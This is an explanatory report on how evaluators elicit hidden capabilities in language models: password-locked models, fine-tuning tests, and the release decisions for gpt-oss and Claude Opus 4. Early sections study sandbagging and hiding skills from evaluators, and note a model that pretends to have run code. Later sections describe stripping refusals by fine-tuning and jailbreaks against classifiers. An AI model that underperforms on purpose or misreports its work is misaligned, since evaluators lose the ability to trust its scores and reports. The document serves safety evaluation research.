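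*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, in experiments on real models, revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough. The pattern held for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap. It is hard to see how so few parameters could hold a whole new skill.

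Transfer between subjects can also suggest that a model already had a skill before fine-tuning. If a model trains on algebra and then does better at geometry, the examples can't have supplied the geometry. If it doesn't improve at geometry, it could lack the skill or be hiding it separately. Transfer also doesn't show that a model was sandbagging, since in the auditing game an honest model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks from one programming example.

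The training method, by contrast, is weak evidence of whether fine-tuning recovered a skill or created one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it already does.

By these standards, it is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether some of the gains in Je and Raffel's experiment, such as the one on the object-swapping puzzle, came from bringing out a latent skill or teaching a new one. The developer should count such a gain either way, but the distinction affects who is likely to obtain it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

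### Are password-locked models too easy?

Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams both warn that their locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to recover. Their models also made some attempt at every problem, so reinforcement learning had attempts to learn from. A model that was really sandbagging might adapt to the training, and it might hold back for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

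There is some evidence that the lock is shallow. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning changed a model's existing abilities very little, and that more fine-tuning could revive an ability that seemed lost. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on two of their four tasks, training a locked model on a few of the weak model's poor answers slightly improved its accuracy. They think this explains only a small part of their main result, but it suggests that the lock is weak, since even bad examples partly undid it.

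To see how much this matters, they trained very small models on a toy task of applying simple functions to strings of digits, with the lock built in from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill as those locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small, and all of them eventually recovered it.

Work from 2026 has moved closer to realistic cases. Le and colleagues used rewards to train models to answer wrongly when a prompt suggested an evaluation, without a fixed password. Their steering method still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap. Learning from rewards is a more natural way to acquire this habit than learning from examples of wrong answers, but the researchers had chosen the reward themselves.

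Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. They fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters they would otherwise have trained, and got 64% of the effect of training them all. The same method produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never found in the model. When they trained all the parameters, this difference disappeared, because the model could then learn any of the three behaviours.

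This gives some support to the idea that training recovers something hidden more easily than it teaches something new, even when the hiding is natural. But Kane and colleagues tested behaviours, such as writing an angry sentence, that any of these models can already produce. A skill such as planning a laboratory procedure could be harder to recover.

Unintentional underperformance may be harder to correct with fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues expect their results to apply less to it than to deliberate sandbagging, because a model that has never performed a task well may need many more examples before it starts to. The finding that one demonstration is enough comes from locked models, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to train an ordinary one.

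### When fine-tuning changes nothing

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a dangerous task and the score doesn't move. How reassuring this is depends on how often the same procedure would have found a skill that was there. Say the evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is hiding the skill, and that a model without the skill would not improve. If the procedure restores 95% of hidden skills, the suspicion falls to

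$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8} \approx 1\%$$

If the procedure restores only half of hidden skills, the estimated probability that the model is hiding one falls to 11%, which may be too high for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

The experiments suggest which procedures warrant the higher figure. Training on good demonstrations of the task itself does, if there are enough of them, perhaps several hundred when the answers are single letters. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model doesn't, because it can leave a model well below its ability. Neither does training on neighbouring tasks, because a model hiding one skill can still hide it afterwards. A flat score under reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill if it almost never succeeded during training, since there was then little to reward.

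An evaluator can also test the procedure directly by password-locking a copy of the model on a similar harmless skill and trying to recover that skill. If the procedure fails on the copy, its failure on the original is very weak evidence that the original lacks the skill. If it succeeds, the data and training settings work, though the 95% is probably still too high for a model that underperforms strategically.

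Even convincing evidence that fine-tuning recovers no hidden skill doesn't show what the model could do with better tools, a larger token budget or enough training to learn the skill from scratch. Anyone can add these once the weights are public, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by training it in dangerous skills.

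## OpenAI's gpt-oss: fine-tuning for the worst case before an open-weight release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

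### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test

OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but nobody can delete the copies already downloaded.

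The safeguards don't last either, because users can switch off any filter outside the model, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals trained into it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Once one person has published an unrestricted version, others can download it without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

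Developers had often tested only the version they released. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates show only how the model behaves when users haven't modified it. On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it always refused to answer, but it scored more than 60% with the refusals removed.

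### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

Lack of know-how, more than lack of money, would probably stop this attacker from building one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, also a seven-figure sum.

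OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, it learned from specialist material and practised using a web browser. Some of the material covered finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill on which it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

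They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks. They considered gpt-oss far below the threshold for that risk, and its ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so they expected the remaining elicitation gap to be small.

For comparison, OpenAI used its own o3, which was available only through the company, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

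### How much was refusal and how much was skill

Four biology tests supplied most of the evidence:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people outside the field rarely have.
- **Long answers:** written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **ProtocolQA:** finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** the same kind of task, using procedures that experts wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

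Wallace and colleagues present most of these scores as charts. The percentages below come from an unofficial summary of the study on the site Paper Notes.

| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Plus web browser | Plus biology training | o3, refusals removed, with browser | Best of the three other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
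| Long answers | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

The model card shows o3 ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, but the study's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead.

On the long answers, 62.5 points of the 71.5-point gain came from the model no longer refusing. On the other three tests, removing refusals changed little because the released model was already answering. The browser added about 8 points on tacit knowledge. The biology training itself added 0.3 to 4.6 points per test. The entire rise on TroubleshootingBench, from 23.0% to 25.7%, equals about one and a half of the 52 questions used.

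Most of the elicitation gap therefore came from removing the refusals and adding a browser, which an attacker could do with far less than a seven-figure budget. A small developer could also find most of such a gap before release. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, so the small gain from biology training is consistent with METR's tentative conclusion about GPT-4 that competent post-training leaves less for others to add.

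One result suggests that the researchers missed some capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran further tests, including one on virology. By the same unofficial figures, gpt-oss scored 42.2% on the virology test with refusals removed, but 36.4% after the browser and the biology training. The supposed worst case therefore scored lower than an earlier stage of the same model, although the difference is about six questions out of 101 and could be due to chance.

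### Repeated answers and repeated attacks

Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts. On the multiple-choice biology test, more votes did not raise the score. Voting corrects random slips, so the model was probably repeating the same mistakes. Other uses of computing time might still help. The model card shows that longer reasoning improved gpt-oss's scores on most ordinary benchmarks, though Wallace and colleagues were already using the highest reasoning setting.

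Fine-tuning helped even less with hacking. The original model never refused these exercises, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 points below o3's. The model had a browser but did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. On five simulated networks, which required a model to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints.

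Those zeros are weaker evidence than the biology scores. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, had trouble with the format of its tools, or gave up early and guessed. Some of these would probably count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that scaffolds that divide the work among several agents have done better elsewhere. They tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model choose among several possible actions at each step, but neither added more than four points.

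An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of exercises solved within $k$ attempts, $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt, and $\alpha$ reflects how far attempts fail for the same reasons, with a value of 1 if attempts are independent. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. If it solved 20% on the first attempt, seven independent attempts would be enough, so needing 367 implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. At that value, a model that fails an exercise once will usually fail it again. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on their own machine can make hundreds of attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't.

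### The argument for release

The case for releasing gpt-oss had three premises:

1. Even after worst-case fine-tuning, gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in biology and hacking.
2. o3 was below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both, so gpt-oss was too.
3. Other developers had already published models with similar biological capability, so gpt-oss would add little risk.

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

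#### Was the fine-tuned model less capable than o3?

gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, even though OpenAI had given it extra biology training that the comparison version of o3 did not get. The clearest difference was on ProtocolQA, where gpt-oss scored 28.2%, o3 39.2% and human experts 54%. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, considered this test especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time.

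In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, although SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough overall. "Below o3" is a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, but some of the outside scores show no gap.

#### Was o3 below the threshold?

OpenAI had classified it that way, but outsiders can't check the classification. METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, "available safeguards, and more". OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

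The mention of safeguards is a problem for the argument. o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor users and block requests. If those safeguards helped keep o3's classification below High, the classification doesn't carry over to a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave them.

METR also described o3 as close to the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would count as High in hindsight, but still thought releasing it made people safer on balance.

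Worst-case fine-tuning let OpenAI measure much of what it would otherwise have guessed when setting a safety margin, but the company still compared the result with a threshold that it keeps private.

METR's review improved the test but did not settle this question. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. Its researchers replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated scores, and added training on mistakes in laboratory procedures. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether the model should be released. METR also did not assess what better-funded groups might do. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model for its own work and then publish the result.

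#### Were comparable open models already available?

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench was an exception, where gpt-oss beat all three comparison models by a statistically significant margin even before fine-tuning.

The comparison understates the rival models' capabilities because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune them or give them a browser on these tests. If a browser had raised Kimi K2's tacit-knowledge score by 8 points, as it did for gpt-oss, Kimi K2 would have scored about 83%, above o3 and above the experts' consensus score of 80%.

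OpenAI asked only how much gpt-oss would add. On that question, this error strengthens the case for release, because the model's real lead over its rivals was probably smaller than it looked. But the error also makes the overall danger more worrying, because matching the existing open models is less reassuring if they were more capable than their scores suggest.

Test scores may also miss part of what gpt-oss added. Far more people can afford to run it than Kimi K2, because it runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure. An attacker could also use a closed model for the harmless parts of a project and an open one for the parts the closed model refuses. An outside reviewer suggested estimating how well open models could do those refused parts. OpenAI declined because closed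 models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in most of its tests. This reasonably explains why those tests couldn't measure the risk, but OpenAI still has no estimate of it.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose the danger line is at 60 points and the best open model scores 50. A developer releases one that scores 53 and correctly says that the difference is within the noise. Other developers then release models that score 56, 59 and 62. Together these releases cross the danger line, even though each added only 3 points to what was already available.

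Something like this happened during OpenAI's own tests. At first the main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. gpt-oss was no safer than before, but the models it was compared with were stronger.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Mowshowitz thinks combining an absolute limit with a relative one is the right rule, provided that a different result would really have stopped the release, but worries that each release can justify the next. The absolute limit stops that process, so keeping it private does more damage than it would for a closed model. Tse and colleagues also recommend lower warning levels for open-weight models, because a company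 that controls access can use safeguards to offset some of the risk.

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. On those estimates, open-weight models would have reached a similar level in the first half of 2026, and the existence of similar models would no longer have been a safe reason to publish another.

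### What later attackers could add

OpenAI's test measured what its researchers could do with 2025 methods, but the weights remain available to anyone with better methods. Computing will probably also get cheaper, which would let more people afford the assumed attack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can now do some biological design work on their own. An attacker could combine gpt-oss with such agents, which OpenAI's simple scaffolds did not include.

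Attackers might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had tried to keep out of gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the pre-training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Yet its researchers found no clear disadvantage in biology when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have its biology data reduced in this way. The reduction seems to have had little effect, which suggests that putting the data back would bring no quick gain. Wallace and colleagues still list further pre-training as a possible source of capability they missed.

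A model's age can also reduce the risk from later elicitation. Once stronger open models are available, a serious attacker has less reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss. Later elicitation is a bigger worry for whichever open model is currently the best.

### What developers have done since

As far as Casper and colleagues knew in August 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Their examples are models from 2025, so they don't show what Google, OpenAI or the Chinese developers did for each release in 2026. Developers may also have run tests they never published.

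OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's report tests how safely the released model behaves when people use it as a chatbot. There is less reason to run a new worst-case test on this model than on a new base model, since anyone could already fine-tune the original gpt-oss.

Among Chinese developers, Z.AI, which publishes its own open-weight models, has given the test the clearest support. It co-wrote the framework in Tse et al. (November 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework makes worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before release, but this is a recommendation and doesn't show that Z.AI or anyone else has run the test.

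Outside testers have mostly examined safeguards. In 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's safeguards held up much better against automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. The open models' final answers often looked safe while their visible reasoning contained the forbidden content. This comparison is useful to a business choosing a model, but like counting refusals, it measures how well safeguards work only while they are in place, and someone who downloads the weights can remove them.

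Outside researchers have the weights, so they could run the missing test themselves. The gpt-oss results suggest that removing refusals and adding a browser would reveal much of the gap in biology, on a far smaller budget than OpenAI assumed. The scores would come too late to stop the release, but they would give the next developer a fairer baseline than the unmodified rival models OpenAI used.

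## Claude Opus 4: releasing a model when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

OpenAI released gpt-oss because it judged the model to be below its threshold for biological risk. Three months earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had released its new closed model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger safeguards as a precaution. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

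### What ASL-3 means

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by users, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. All of Anthropic's earlier models ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and theft by most attackers without state backing.

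The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May required ASL-3 for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For Opus 4, the main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what goes into and comes out of Claude and block certain material. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they covered only biological weapons at first. An attacker would need help with a long series of steps, so the classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which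 makes it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

### How the policy dealt with elicitation

Under the policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

To rule out a dangerous capability, testers had to show more than a low score. They had to show that researchers with resources comparable to those of "realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that someone might jailbreak or steal the model, so they tested versions without safety training and considered what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

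The policy also allowed for later improvement, the $G$ in the safety margin. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach the threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group. Anthropic wanted to account for someone improving the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stealing it in the months after testing. But the policy gave no figure for $G$. Anthropic asked for informal forecasts instead and acknowledged that these effects were very hard to estimate.

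Anthropic required a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. It counted those improvements in months because it had no way to measure them. The six-month trigger meant that a model could need retesting even if nobody had changed it, and that the allowance $G$ only had to last until the next round of tests.

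For Opus 4, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, with and without safety training, and gave the decision-makers the scores from all of them. On one virology task, the finished model scored higher than the versions without safety training, so testing only those versions would have understated its ability.

### The biological-weapons trial

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. They could use its extended reasoning and research tools, but got no hints about how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

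Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released at the same time), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3.

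With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. This left Opus 4 a safety margin of 7 points, which is smaller than the ±13-point range given for each of the two scores. If that range is the spread among about nine participants, a rough calculation puts the true uplift between 1.8 and 3.6. If it is a confidence interval, the range for the uplift is wider still. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9, above 2.8.

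An unmeasured elicitation gap could also have used up the 7-point margin. Adding only a web browser raised gpt-oss's score on one biology test by about 8 points. Opus 4 already had research tools, but an attacker might have months instead of two days, along with expert prompting or a version fine-tuned on biology.

The trial could also have overstated the danger. Writing a plan doesn't require materials, laboratory skill or persistence, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are much weaker evidence than real-world attempts, but used a similar threshold to be cautious.

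No result in this trial could have reached the upper figure, because five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means the difference between the groups' scores, since it would have required a score of 105%. Because the control group scored so high, the trial could clear Opus 4 or leave the question open, but it could not show that the model exceeded the threshold.

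### Why Sonnet 4 passed

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a high score indicates that it has crossed the threshold. A model can score too high to be ruled out but too low to be ruled in. The virology tasks below, in which a model works through acquiring a dangerous virus, have one score level for ruling out and another for ruling in.

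| Test | Anthropic's levels | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, over five attempts | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, over five attempts | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | Concern at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

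Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one virology task but not on the other. Deloitte's experts thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. These results seem inconclusive.

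The case for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was weaker than the decision suggests. Its scores on both virology tasks were too high to rule out the capability, and Anthropic noted only that the model was below the rule-in level. The better evidence came from the uplift trial, where Sonnet 4 users would have needed another 28 points to reach an uplift of 2.8, and from experts who found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

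The trial also wasn't the only reason for the Opus 4 decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before they became necessary, and to start improving them. The trial results gave it a good reason to keep that plan.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT Agent, which combines a model related to o3 with a browser and a command line. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

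OpenAI's own tests did not show a large improvement. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and scored below the experts' consensus on laboratory procedures and tacit knowledge. SecureBio found a clearer improvement on tasks that required searching the literature. On ten very hard questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

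SecureBio's testing also had an elicitation problem. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A tester who saw only those scores would have underestimated what the agent could do.

OpenAI justified its caution by considering several releases together. Its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and it made a good argument that a series of small improvements could push a model over that threshold even if none looked important by itself. But less than three weeks later, OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than o3. It took less care over these weights than over the product, even though only the product could be withdrawn.

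In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praises OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent as an example for other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for different reasons, however. Anthropic's policy required it to act when it could not rule out the capability, and it published the uplift figures it used. OpenAI made a judgement about a threshold for which it had published no numbers.

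### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's failure on a test can't rule out a dangerous capability, because the testers' methods may just have been too weak. In one hacking test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory errors. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might still learn what it is missing from material in its prompt.

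The reply is that a release decision requires only an upper bound on what particular attackers could get from the model before the next assessment. This idea underlies Joshua Clymer's human-bounding elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart accept it in principle for misuse. If testers are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, the testers' failure to elicit them is evidence of safety. Testers can have that advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use versions without safety training and attackers can't, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that current tests would miss important dangers. They also noted that the reply doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities no human had managed to elicit.

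Anthropic's policy used the attacker-specific version of the claim, which covers only realistic attackers, widely accessible techniques and the period until the next assessment. Anthropic could not establish even this limited claim about Opus 4 for the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied its rule that a model counts as over a threshold unless shown to be below it. It did use the attacker-specific argument to conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

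The ASL-4 threshold concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts, for example by designing new weapons. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the automated tests for this level and could not complete them consistently, even after extensive elicitation with biology tools. Experts also thought it was unlikely to substantially help other experts develop new weapons.

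ASL-3 security does not cover states that target Anthropic with new methods of attack. Anthropic excluded these states because testing should already have confirmed that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Its tests therefore had to rule out serious help to the attackers who might be best able to steal the weights and fine-tune them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a state's resources, or even find out what they are, since that information is secret.

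They also give the best counterargument, which is that a state with its own experts has little reason to spend heavily on eliciting the capabilities of a model that is not much better than those experts. This was a plausible defence of the Opus 4 decision, but it weakens as models improve.

### What the precaution costs

Classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, such as a vaccine researcher's question about a virus. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests and said it had greatly reduced such mistakes since the research stage. It also offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. The classifiers also add a "moderate" amount of computing to each request. Anthropic did not quantify either drawback in its report, so outsiders could not weigh them against the reduction in risk.

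The burden on biologists appears to have grown with later models. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, passes some questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions it passes on "sometimes comically" broad. That is one blogger's impression, but a novice attacker's question can look like a researcher's, so a classifier that catches more attackers will usually stop more researchers too.

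The developer of a closed model can relax these safeguards after release. Anthropic said it might loosen or remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer that publishes weights doesn't have this option, and Anthropic's policy says that a model with public weights might never meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. If such a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it would have to withhold the weights to be equally cautious.

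The other drawback is that once a company puts every new model in the same category, the category no longer shows which models need extra protection. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. A year later, it gave the same label to both GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's assessments still distinguished between some models in 2026. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons, though it was uncertain. For the strongest models, the company now has to decide whether they reach the next threshold.

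### Claude Opus 4.6: saturated tests

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same problem with its ASL-4 thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the automated biology tests for that level as largely saturated: the model scored too high for them to rule anything out. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out level on all six computational biology tasks. It also scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on part of the set. These scores remove one reason to believe that Opus 4.6 couldn't help a state build a weapon, though they don't show that it could.

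Anthropic relied instead on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not generally consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had said in advance that it would be concerned only if some participants fully succeeded.

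In the other trial, PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Participants using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out the instructions in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either threshold, so the change did not affect its release. But later models could now bring the average down to 1.8 without triggering the warning, when the automated tests no longer provided a second check.

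The amount of time people had is a bigger problem for interpreting this trial:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Errors fell as people had more time, even though the newest model was not given the most time. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. Time is a form of elicitation here, because it lets people ask more questions and check more answers. A state programme would have far more than four days, and the trial doesn't show how many errors would remain with that much time.

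Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI research. Its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, and Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for it. On a task that involved speeding up code, the model's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with the usual scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

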